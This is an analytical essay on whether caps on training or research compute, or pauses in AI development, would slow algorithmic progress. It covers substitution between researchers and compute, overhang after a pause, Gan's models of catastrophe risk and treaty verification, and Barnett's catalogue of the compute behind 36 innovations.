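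A commenter on Josephson's essay about algorithmic progress made a simpler estimate for a fivefold cut, assuming that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute. With the same human researchers, algorithmic progress would be about half as fast. If AI did all the research, progress would be about 3.5 times slower, because the company could also run fewer AI researchers. These estimates leave out the loss of training compute, which is one reason the slowdowns are smaller than the factor of six.

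### Whether researchers can replace experiment compute

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, the elasticity is the percentage by which laboratories increase the compute they use per researcher. Above 1, researchers and compute are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits progress. At 0, they must be used in fixed proportions, so extra researchers achieve nothing without extra compute.

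The usual formula for research effort is

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

where K is compute, L is labour, σ (sigma) is the elasticity, and today's K and L both count as 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. The weights of one half are an assumption. The table applies it to a tenfold cut in research compute.

| Elasticity (σ) | Research effort after the cut, with the same staff | Staff needed to restore the old effort | Most that unlimited staff could achieve with no cut |
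|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 46% | 2.5 times as many | No limit |
| 1 | 32% | 10 times as many | No limit |
| 0.71 | 24% | No number is enough | 5.7 times today's effort |
| 0 | 10% | No number is enough | Today's effort |

With an elasticity of 2.58, then, a laboratory could offset a severe cut by hiring. With 0.71 it never could.

Researchers have mostly debated how limited compute slows AI research in connection with a software intelligence explosion, a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI methods ever faster without additional hardware. Epoch AI argued that compute would be a bottleneck. It lacked a good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute in AI research, so it cited a figure of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and concluded that such an explosion would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold.

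Tom Davidson answered this in his research note for Forethought. The manufacturing estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, and he thinks it heroic to extend them over several factors of ten. They also cover only the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. He argues that research depends on experiments rather than compute itself, and that better algorithms allow more experiments on the same chips. His best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. If ρ is −0.2 and compute is fixed, unlimited researchers could speed up progress by at most about 32-fold. He gives a 10–40% chance that AI could raise effective compute by a factor of 100,000 within a year on existing hardware.

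A commenter went further and rejected using the formula for low elasticities. Compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in thirteen years, and the number of researchers by three or four. If the two were strong complements, the commenter argued, researchers would long ago have become so scarce relative to compute that more compute would be nearly worthless, and companies would be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on it, which they plainly are not. Davidson found this a persuasive argument against the simple version of the model.

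This argument is weaker if the necessary input is near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the largest training runs. The number of these experiments has not grown sharply, because the largest runs have grown about as fast as the compute available for experiments, or faster. But Davidson replies that near-frontier experiments probably became fewer over the past decade, and algorithmic progress did not slow down.

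Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes. When they replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, the estimate was −0.10, statistically no different from 0, which makes experiments and labor almost perfect complements.

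Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year. In the near-frontier version, this assumption fixes the number of experiments in advance, so only headcount can vary once the regression holds training compute constant. The substitutes result is also fragile, because one of their own checks, which prices compute differently, gives 0.89, slightly on the side of complements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 review by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, calls the findings inconclusive.

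If research depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest run, as the near-frontier version assumes, a training-run cap would let a laboratory run more of these experiments each year. The largest run would stop growing while the stock of chips continued to grow. This assumption leaves the least room for replacing compute with people, but it is quite favourable to the idea that a training-run cap would help research.

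Moving compute from final training runs to experiments might help only a little. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, so moving all of it to experiments would have given researchers a one-time increase of 11% in compute.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put rough numbers on the middle case, an elasticity of 1. Based on OpenAI's spending, they give compute a weight of about two-thirds in research and people one-third. They estimate that each year research compute grew 3.7-fold, staff 2.3-fold and efficiency threefold. These figures imply that if research compute stopped growing while staff kept growing at the same rate, efficiency would eventually grow only about 1.3-fold a year. For efficiency to keep growing threefold a year, staff would have to grow more than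 thirtyfold a year.

No laboratory can hire people at that rate, but one might be able to run that many AI researchers. In the model calibrated by Cunningham and colleagues, progress would accelerate without further growth in compute or human staff if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is rising. A freeze on compute would therefore slow research today, but it is less certain that it would do so in a few years.

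To get better evidence, Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### Fixed budgets and growing ones

A cap might also matter less over time because additional compute brings diminishing returns. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one whose budget grows exponentially. Both use the same algorithms and benefit from the same improvements in chips. They measure performance by loss, the error a model makes when predicting text:

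loss = k × C^(−α) + L₀

Here C is effective compute, L₀ = 1.7 is error that no amount of compute removes, and k = 1070 and α = 0.155 describe how the rest shrinks. After t years the gap between the two developers is

gap = k × [(g × h)^t × C₀]^(−α) − k × [(g × h × i)^t × C₀]^(−α)

where C₀ is the compute both start with, g = 2.8 is yearly growth from better algorithms, h = 1.4 is growth from better chips, and i = 3.57 is growth in the larger developer's spending. The gap widens at first. It peaks after a little over three years and then narrows, since both developers approach the same floor. With an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly, the peak comes after about ten years.

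The same formula applies to a cap on training runs if the capped developer gains only from better algorithms, at 2.8-fold a year, while the uncapped one also increases its training compute fivefold a year. Under those assumptions, the formula gives a gap in loss that would peak a little under four years after the cap began, so the cap would have most of its effect early.

That conclusion depends heavily on loss being the right measure. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, time horizon has no ceiling, and the ratio of the uncapped world's time horizon to the capped world's keeps rising. Three years of fivefold growth in training compute would make the time horizon in the uncapped world about nine times as long as in the capped one, even if efficiency grew equally fast in both. Time horizon is probably the more relevant measure for anyone worried about AI agents that work unsupervised for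 weeks.

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Two models can have nearly the same loss even though only one has learned arithmetic, and the larger developer's lead lasts longer on tasks that need several correct steps in a row. They are also unsure whether the result holds for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), where models learn from more than human text. Among existing models, those that need little compute to run have caught up quickly with the best ones, but the data on those trained with little compute are inconclusive.

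Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on total compute may not be enough to stop powerful AI from spreading, and that governments may have to regulate data, algorithms or research as well. However, the small developer in their case gets its algorithms from a field in which others keep scaling. Under a worldwide cap nobody would be scaling, so g might fall.

### What the models hold fixed

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pre-training efficiency has improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. The models above don't include this difference, so they probably overestimate research progress under a low cap.

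These models also leave out some inputs for convenience. The main model of Whitfill and colleagues includes only experiment compute, which rules out a software intelligence explosion from the start, as they acknowledge. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead focuses on whether AI labour can replace human labour and leaves experiment bottlenecks to later research.

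A more important limitation for the efficiency objection is that all of these models treat research as a single pool, so a FLOP spent on a minor adjustment to the Transformer counts the same as one spent on a radically different design. The values of λ and β come from years when laboratories were free to scale, and the models apply them unchanged to a world where scaling is forbidden. The objection is that a cap would change what researchers look for. A model whose only research input is experiment compute cannot represent that change, so its forecast of slower progress cannot count as evidence against the objection.

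In these models, more effort alone would not bring lasting faster growth, because researchers soon meet harder problems. If the Chinese firms' 49% increase in research spending applied to every input of AI research, including experiment compute, efficiency would end up about 46% higher than otherwise, with λ/β at 0.95. This one-time gain equals about four months of progress at threefold growth a year. If only the staff grew by 49%, the gain would be about 13%, or six weeks of progress. The earlier estimate of 5.1-fold growth a year could therefore hold only briefly. A cap would speed up the search for long only if researchers found a direction in which good ideas are much more plentiful than in the one they left.

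## Models of what happens when a pause ends

A pause that stops training but not chip production stores up compute, whatever it does to the search for better methods. The size of the later jump depends on how much of that compute developers can turn into capability once they may train again. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman described two models. In one, a developer that stops for two years soon reaches the point it would have reached without stopping, so the overhang is large. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate and every later model arrives two years late, so there is no overhang. Stein-Perlman thought the truth was somewhere between the two but did not know where.

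How far a developer would catch up after a pause depends partly on how much weaker a model trained with 10^28 FLOP today would be than one trained with the same compute in a few years. A run of that size would use about twenty times the compute of the largest known training run. Catch-up also depends on whether a laboratory could carry out such a run at short notice without wasting much of the extra compute. Developers learn from each run, so a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better for one that had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier. Existing models also speed up research, and their users supply data for training later ones. A paused developer loses part of these benefits, so Stein-Perlman considered complete catch-up unrealistic.

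A jump also requires the restriction to end abruptly. A ceiling on training that never ends and that nobody can evade would prevent a jump, whatever laboratories could do without it. But a ceiling may expire without being renewed, a court may strike it down, or a government may repeal it for fear of a foreign rival. Stein-Perlman therefore advised governments to plan what comes after a ceiling, and preferred a gradually rising ceiling or safety audits of training runs to a ceiling that simply ends.

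### The case that a pause backfires, and the replies

In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would backfire through overhang. A pause backfires this way only if the later jump takes away something the pause does not make up for, usually said to be time to work with strong models. Stein-Perlman thought that time is most valuable for safety shortly before AI becomes very dangerous, because researchers then have more powerful models to study and know better what such models are like. A pause followed by a jump adds years early on, when they are less useful, and removes months near the end.

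The growth rates given earlier can be used to estimate how large a jump might be. Suppose a three-year pause stops all training of stronger models, while efficiency keeps growing threefold a year and the chips available to a developer grow 2.5-fold a year, as fast as chip sales. When the pause ends, the developer could train with about 16 times the compute and 27 times the efficiency, or about 420 times the effective compute. Without a pause, training compute would have grown fivefold a year, and effective compute would have grown about 3,400-fold. The developer would still be behind where it would have been, but would gain a little over two years of normal progress in a single training run.

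Supporters of a pause reply that it gains time even if developers catch up completely afterward. If superhuman AI would otherwise arrive in two years, a three-year pause that everybody obeys delays it by at least one year. If it would otherwise take more than three years to arrive and developers catch up completely, the pause doesn't delay it.

They also doubt that developers could use up an overhang fast enough to do much harm. Many people who worry about overhang expect AI to go from roughly human level to far beyond it within a year or two even without one. An overhang would then take away valuable time only if it let developers cover the same distance in a few months. Some steps must happen in sequence, such as learning from one large training run how to do the next, and stored chips would not shorten all of them.

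The most contested reply is that the stock of chips at the end of a pause would be smaller than the trend before the pause implies. If laboratories are not allowed to train stronger models, they will want fewer chips. Manufacturers will then invest less in better designs and new factories, investors will finance fewer data centres, and fewer people will enter the field.

Critics answer that people also buy such chips to run existing models and play video games, that factories already under construction would open anyway, and that production capacity limits supply more than demand does. Their argument is the stronger one if the pause covers only the largest runs. Final training runs probably use only a small share of research and development compute, so stopping them would directly remove little demand. A long pause that also stopped experiments would remove much more, and laboratories that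 order data centres years ahead would have less reason to build for models they could not train.

### Gan's model of research speed

These arguments leave open how fast development would go once it resumed. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model from which one can calculate it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows a laboratory from the point where AI fully automates software engineering to the point where it surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He measures capability F on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 between these milestones. Its speed is

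dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^½

where K is all the laboratory's compute, x is the share that goes to capability research, and φ(F) (phi) is how productive research is when models of capability F help with it. Gan sets φ so that research at the end is ten times as fast as at the start for the same compute.

Because the speed of research grows with the square root of research compute, quadrupling the compute doubles the speed. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, or quadruples in a year, so research capacity doubles every year at any given capability. At full speed, the laboratory spends half of its compute on capability research and completes development in 18 months. Progress is slow at first but accelerates, and the upper half of the capability scale takes only about three months.

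To see what a pause does, one can add up research capacity over time. The total accumulated by month t is proportional to 2^(t/12) − 1. Development at full speed therefore takes 2^1.5 − 1, or 1.83 units. A pause over the first 12 months forgoes one unit, which the laboratory has to make up afterwards. Gan's catch-up formula for a pause that starts in month z and lasts d months can be written as

2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(z/12) × (2^(d/12) − 1)

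where T is the month in which development ends. With z = 0 and d = 12, the right-hand side is 2.83 + 1 = 3.83, so T is 23.2.

If compute also stops growing during the pause, the laboratory resumes where it stopped and finishes at month 30. Limiting capability research to 7.7% of compute instead of 50% gives the same finish date. This lowers research capacity by a factor of √(50/7.7), or 2.55, so the finishing month T satisfies 2^(T/12) − 1 = 2.55 × 1.83, which gives T = 30.0.

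| Restriction | Development ends at month | Months spent in the upper half of the capability scale |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 2.9 |
| 12-month pause at the start, compute keeps growing | 23.2 | 2.1 |
| 12-month pause at the start, compute frozen | 30 | 2.9 |
| Research held to 7.7% of compute for the first 12 months | 21.4 | 2.4 |
| Research held to 7.7% of compute throughout | 30 | 3.8 |
| Research compute held at its starting amount throughout | 31.7 | 7.6 |

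Gan reports that the pause with growing compute delays the end by 5.2 months and that a permanent 7.7% share puts it at month 30. The other figures for restrictions are calculated from his formulas.

Development would still finish at month 18 with full catch-up in Stein-Perlman's sense, and at month 30 if it resumed at the old rate. When compute grows, Gan's laboratory recovers 6.8 of the 12 months it lost. The overhang consists entirely of chips, because it disappears when compute is frozen.

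The last column shows that right after the pause, the laboratory passes through each level of capability twice as fast as it otherwise would have. The speedup shrinks over time because the extra compute matters less as total research capacity grows, but development is still 35% faster at the end. The laboratory spends about three weeks less in the upper half of the scale, where Gan puts most of the danger.

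Comparing a 12-month pause with a permanent cap somewhat understates the pause's relative effect. A cap that also lasts 12 months delays the end by only 3.4 months, against 5.2 for the pause. The permanent cap looks stronger because it still applies when development would otherwise be fastest. A cap set as a share of compute also loosens as the laboratory's total compute grows. After about 16 months, 7.7% of that total is more than the laboratory originally used for research. A research-compute cap fixed in FLOP would not loosen, which is why the last row of the table shows by far the slowest passage through the upper half.

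Longer pauses delay completion by a larger share of their own length. A 12-month pause delays it by a little under half that time, but by the same formula a 24-month pause delays it by 12.5 months and a 36-month pause by 21.6. Development after a longer pause is also much more abrupt. The laboratory would finish in 3.6 months instead of 18 after a three-year pause, and in less than one month after a five-year pause. Compute would have grown about a thousandfold over those five years, and nobody knows whether research speed would still rise as the square root of compute. Stein-Perlman's point about learning from one run to the next matters most here, and Gan's equations leave it out.

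The growth rate of compute affects the result less. If a laboratory's compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, and development at full speed still took 18 months, development with a 12-month pause would finish at month 24.7 instead of 23.2.

The model covers only a pause on all capability research, so methods do not improve during the pause and no efficiency overhang builds up. If a pause stopped only large training runs, researchers would keep improving their methods on smaller ones, and the laboratory would catch up faster than in the model.

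### How Gan turns speed into risk

A short delay followed by rapid progress could be better or worse than steady progress, depending on where the danger comes from. Gan distinguishes two kinds. State hazard comes from keeping a model in operation, and it adds up with every month spent at that level of capability. Step hazard comes from moving on to a stronger model that may behave in unfamiliar ways, and it grows with every gain in capability. Together they give the hazard per month:

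λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

Here h is state hazard, k is step hazard per unit of capability, and S is the accumulated knowledge from safety research, which reduces both hazards. If H is the total hazard over all months, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Gan takes the 75% probability at full speed, which corresponds to H = 1.39, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, whose proposed rules for AI companies he compares. He splits H equally between the two kinds of hazard and places three-quarters of it in the upper half of the capability scale. He describes these figures as assumptions for a scenario, not estimates.

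To isolate the effect of speed, Gan considers the case in which safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points, to about 70%. The pause itself adds only 0.028 to the total hazard, because the model in use during that year is not yet very dangerous. Afterwards the laboratory passes through the dangerous levels faster, which avoids 0.201 of hazard.

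In this calculation, a pause that starts later can be harmful because the laboratory spends the year using a more dangerous model. A 12-month pause raises the probability if it starts after month 12.8, and one that starts in month 15 raises it by 7.7 points. Holding research to 7.7% of compute throughout also raises it by 5.4 points, because the laboratory spends longer at every level and learns nothing from the extra time.

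In this case, the early pause helps because of the overhang. The rapid catch-up that critics of pauses fear makes Gan's laboratory safer, because the laboratory spends less time at the capability levels where its models are most dangerous. This depends on state hazard rising steeply with capability. If state hazard were the same at every level, risk would depend only on the total time, and any pause would raise it.

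The size of the effect depends on the assumed 75% probability at full speed. In 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% probability of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. Scaling the hazard down in proportion to match that figure would reduce the benefit of the early pause to about 2.7 points and leave the turning point at month 12.8. If development is slower and takes 36 months, Gan finds a benefit of 2.3 points and a turning point at month 30.

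Economists had made a similar argument about technology in general. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that stagnation is not safe if some dangerous technology already exists. In an earlier version, they argued that faster development may lower the risk that a catastrophe ever happens, because it shortens the time people spend at each level of technology and makes them richer, so they are willing to give up more for safety. The 2025 version concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

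### When danger grows faster than speed

Gan's result for the early pause depends on the assumption that step hazard is proportional to speed. If a laboratory catches up twice as fast, the danger per month doubles, but the catch-up takes half as long, so the total danger stays the same.

That may be wrong. A laboratory that advances very fast has less time to test each model before it trains the next, and governments have less time to respond. Gan, citing a January 2026 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, acknowledges that a rapid catch-up could add risk if hazard rose more than proportionally with speed, which he identifies as the overhang worry.

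The early pause would raise the probability of catastrophe instead of lowering it if the monthly step hazard rose with more than roughly the 1.6th power of speed. This threshold is calculated from Gan's equations, with the hazard kept at Gan's values on the full-speed path. If the hazard rose with the square of speed, for example, a laboratory that covered a stretch of capability twice as fast would face four times the hazard for half as long, so its total would double. The early pause would then add about 0.29 of step hazard, more than the net 0.17 it saves otherwise, and the probability of catastrophe would rise by about 2.7 points instead of falling by 4.7.

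Gan assumes a power of 1 rather than estimating it, so the figure of 4.72 points is weak evidence that overhang is harmless. The figure does show that people who expect harm from a jump need to explain why the same gains in capability are more dangerous when they come quickly.

A laboratory that advances slowly has more time for productive safety research, which would lower the risk. In Gan's main scenario, a month of such research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard. He chose that number so that a 12-month pause with no growth in compute would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, the AI Futures Project's judgement of what a regime of outside risk assessments could achieve. The size of the benefit is thus largely an assumption, but his comparisons between different pauses are still informative.

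One of them concerns what a laboratory does after a pause. If it moves its research compute to safety research for 12 months, starting in month 1.5, and then returns to full speed with all its new chips, the probability falls to 20%. If it pauses at the start and afterwards uses only as much compute for capability research as it would have used without the pause, the probability falls to 15%. Because the laboratory's compute quadruples during the year, capability research then takes one-eighth of it instead of half. Development follows the old path exactly a year late, and the laboratory has 18 more months for safety work instead of about 11.

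To prevent a jump, a government could therefore limit the share of compute that goes to research when a pause ends and let laboratories use the stored compute to serve customers. This resembles the gradually rising ceiling that Stein-Perlman recommended. The limit would need as much enforcement as the pause did, since every laboratory would have the chips to go faster.

### When a pause is worth most

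The best time for a pause depends on how much safety researchers can learn from the models they have at that moment. Gan compares the gain and the cost of one month's delay with the formula

value of a month = m × A − w

where m is the knowledge that a month of safety research adds, A is all the hazard still to come, and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the present model in use. At the start, with safety research at its usual level, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. It falls as development proceeds, because less hazard remains to be reduced and the present model becomes more dangerous. From month 15.9 it is negative. The formula assumes that the laboratory afterwards repeats the path it would have followed, so it leaves the overhang out.

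Nick Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers a similar balance between safety and exposure. According to Gan, Bostrom's model has several phases, and a later pause can be worth more because stronger AI models make safety research more productive. Bostrom also lists a compute overhang as one way a pause can backfire.

Gan tests the point about later pauses in his own scenario, again with a laboratory that returns slowly to its old path. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of development, an immediate pause is still best. An immediate pause is also best, to within a few hundredths of a point, if half of all safety knowledge becomes useless as models change. Waiting helps noticeably only when he combines both assumptions. The best pause then starts in month 9.2 and lowers the probability of catastrophe by 47.9 points, compared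 with 44.8 for an immediate one.

Waiting nine months gains only three points over an immediate pause, and the risk of waiting too long is large because half of the capability gain comes in the last three months. A government that aimed for month 9 but needed another six months to agree on the details would miss almost all of the useful period. In the slower, 36-month scenario, the best start under the same conditions is month 26.1, and the advantage over an immediate pause grows to 6.2 points.

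### Overhang during a pause between rivals

Unused compute can also make it easier to cheat before a pause ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a pause agreed between two countries, one of which is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader's methods, with copying accounting for 81% of its progress at first. If the leader stopped alone, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because it would have less and less left to copy.

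If both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same. But compute keeps growing, so the later the trailing country began a secret programme, the faster it could close the gap. This would take 12 months if the programme began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after one year and 5.7 months if it began after two. The leading country would have that long to discover the programme and resume its own development.

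Gan then asks how long both countries would find the agreement worth keeping. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 1.0 from an open race and 3.2 from a secret advance that the other side does not respond to. A country that cheats and gets caught in time ends up in the race. Cheating has no higher expected payoff than cooperating if the chance of getting caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

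As the time to respond gets shorter, inspectors have to work harder to keep that chance at 32%. Each country will pay for inspections only up to what it gains from the agreement, which is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. At the cost Gan assumes, inspections reach that limit 18.9 months into the pause, when the follower could catch up in 6.9 months. From then on, the agreement is no longer worth its cost.

The date shifts a good deal with the assumptions:

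- If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement lasts 10.9 months.
- If inspections cost half as much, it lasts 31.8 months. If they cost twice as much, it never starts.
- If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperation becomes more valuable and the agreement lasts 25.5 months.
- If the follower has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research, it can catch up in 4.4 months from the outset, and no agreement is possible at the assumed cost of inspections.

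Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of inspections for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast for any real treaty. But the decline in response time requires fewer assumptions, only that a rival's research speeds up with compute and that the stock of compute keeps growing.

It is less clear whether a shorter response time matters. In Gan's own scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader's paused models, but the leader has far more research capacity once it resumes and still wins the race, in month 39.6. A secret advance is therefore dangerous only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example if a country could exploit it militarily before the other catches up.

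The benefit of the agreement also depends on whether the second country's development remains dangerous after the first country finishes. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe by the time the first country finishes is 80% if both race and 7% if both pause for 24 months. If the second country's development does remain dangerous, the figures rise to 99% and 79%.

Limiting chips during the pause would directly address the loss of response time. Under Gan's equations, if neither country's compute grew while both complied, then two years into the pause the follower would still need at least 12 months to catch up. To enforce the limit, inspectors would have to count chips as well as watch how laboratories use them.

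## What past algorithmic improvements needed in compute

People who model AI research have to assume how strongly progress depends on experiments. We can check this more directly by looking at past research, because papers that introduce a new method usually describe the models trained to test it. If the methods in today's language models came from small experiments, a cap on compute would not have prevented their discovery.

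### What 36 innovations cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, published by Peter Barnett in July 2025, catalogues 36 pre-training methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including methods inherited from their predecessors. The two models were among the best downloadable models at the time of their release, and their developers had described the training in detail. Barnett chose methods that developers had used, regardless of how often other researchers cited them.

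For each method, he estimated the compute used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, including models trained only for comparison, and added up the results. He also recorded the hardware's capacity in TFLOP/s, or trillions of FLOP per second. An H100, the Nvidia chip he uses as a reference, has a capacity of about 1,000 TFLOP/s.

| Method | Year | What it does | FLOP for all experiments | Hardware (TFLOP/s) |
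|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Splits text into common fragments | 9.0 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | 2017 | Basic design of today's language models | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| ZeRO | 2019 | Spreads a model's memory needs over many chips | Almost none | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Reduces data transfers within a chip | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | Divide compute between model size and data | 1.05 × 10^23 | Unknown |
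| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Trains a model to predict several steps ahead | 3.85 × 10^23 | Unknown |

"Attention Is All You Need" trained all its Transformer models on a single machine with eight chips. Testing ZeRO takes many chips but little computation, because ZeRO leaves the result of the calculation unchanged and nobody has to train a whole model to check that it works. Nine of the 36 methods used almost no FLOP, mostly for the same reason.

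Among the other 27, the FLOP used for experiments grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware capacity grew 2.14-fold (1.44 to 2.76). Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. But the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year over much of this period, so the experiments behind new methods shrank relative to them.

### What a cap would have prevented

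A cap at the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the catalogued methods, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The GPT-2 figure applies to a cap on research compute, because Barnett compares it with the total for all the experiments in a paper. A cap on training runs at current legal levels would not have stopped any of the 36 methods. Even multi-token prediction, the method that used the most compute, took less than a twentieth of the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP across all its experiments. That total is also below the limit of 10^24 FLOP in a proposed international agreement that Forethought discusses.

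However, the figure of one half is an average over ten years. All eight of the 2024 entries in Barnett's table used more compute than GPT-2's training did, so a research compute budget of that size would have excluded them all. Seven of them used more than thirty times as much. If the trend continues, Barnett expects the median method that needs significant compute to take about 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and median hardware capacity to reach about 1,000 H100s. He thinks caps at those levels might slow progress.

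The result for eight H100s is harder to interpret. Thirteen of the 36 entries have no hardware figure, and ten of those used more than 10^22 FLOP, so the missing entries include most of the compute-intensive ones. But seven of the nine methods known to have used more than eight H100s' worth of hardware are techniques for spreading training over many chips, which are of little use to a researcher allowed only eight.

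Researchers with few chips can also run them for longer. At full speed, eight H100s would perform about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, which is more than any of the methods used except multi-token prediction. Actual experiments would take longer because chips rarely reach full speed. A limit on chips would have delayed many of these discoveries rather than prevented them.

### What the catalogue leaves out

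Barnett acknowledges several gaps, most of which make the methods look cheaper than they were:

- **Failed experiments.** Papers report what worked. Researchers may have spent a great deal of compute on ideas they abandoned, and Barnett treats his totals as a lower bound on what they used. They are not a lower bound on what they needed, since they might have managed with less.
- **Validation at scale.** A laboratory may test a published method again before risking a large run on it. DeepSeek did this with a technique that teaches models to fill gaps in text, and its tests used about a third more compute than the original paper's.
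- **Earlier work.** The total for each method covers only the paper that introduced it, not the research that led up to it.
- **Closed laboratories.** OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not publish all their methods, and their experiments may be much larger.
- **Post-training.** This used to take far less compute than pre-training, so its methods may have been cheaper to develop. That is changing as laboratories spend more on reinforcement learning.

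A more important limitation for the efficiency objection is that the catalogue describes research from a time when leading laboratories had plenty of compute. Barnett expects that under a strict cap, researchers would run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones sooner. He also finds it plausible that they would turn to methods that need less compute both to develop and to use. He has no data on how much researchers would adapt.

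The catalogue is evidence of how much a cap might slow research, but not of whether a cap might speed it up. Checking the 36 known methods against a compute limit can only rule methods out, so even if all of them fit, the result would mean no slowdown. The count cannot include methods that researchers would have found only because compute was scarce.

The list of inventors is slightly more relevant to whether scarce compute speeds up invention. Barnett attributes seven of the 36 methods to academics, who have long had less compute than companies. The seven include byte-pair encoding and FlashAttention, so scarcity clearly doesn't prevent useful inventions, but seven out of 36 is little sign that it leads to more of them. The comparison is crude, because companies employ many of the researchers and tend to cite their own work. For example, DeepSeek developed five of the 17 methods listed for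 DeepSeek-V3.

Barnett also counts every method equally, although some saved far more compute than others. If the methods that saved the most work only in large models, a cap that permits half of the methods might permit much less than half of the progress.

### Improvements that depend on scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, a paper by a University of Chicago group that included Josephson, calls an improvement compute-dependent if it helps mainly in large models, and compute-independent if it saves a similar proportion of compute at every scale. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much compute as the old one for the same performance, and a gain below 1 means it needs more.

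The first estimates of the gains came from published results. In the original English-to-French translation tests, for example, the smaller Transformer needed 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, while the best earlier model had needed 7.7 × 10^19. A larger Transformer roughly matched a combination of older models that had needed about fifty times its compute. These comparisons put the Transformer's gain in compute efficiency at 20 to 50 times.

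They then trained small language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) for 50,000 steps each. For each improvement, they counted how many steps a model with that change needed to reach the final loss of an unmodified model.

| Improvement | Classification | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
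|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
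| Rotary embeddings, layer normalisation and FlashAttention combined | Independent | Not estimated | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Attention is the part of a Transformer that compares each word with the others. Sparse attention skips some of these comparisons, and multi-query attention saves memory by sharing some of the stored results. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parts for each piece of text. FlashAttention is faster, but its gain is about 1 because it does the same arithmetic.

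The experiments support the classification only weakly. Sparse attention and multi-query attention did less harm in the larger model, but neither showed a gain over the unmodified one. The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent, because sparse attention reached a lower loss than the unmodified model at the larger size, which by the group's own definition should mean a gain of at least 1. The combined gain from the supposedly independent improvements fell from 3.48 to 1.80 in the larger model. Two sizes this close together cannot establish a trend, and the runs stopped long before the models had finished learning.

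### How much of the measured progress needed scale

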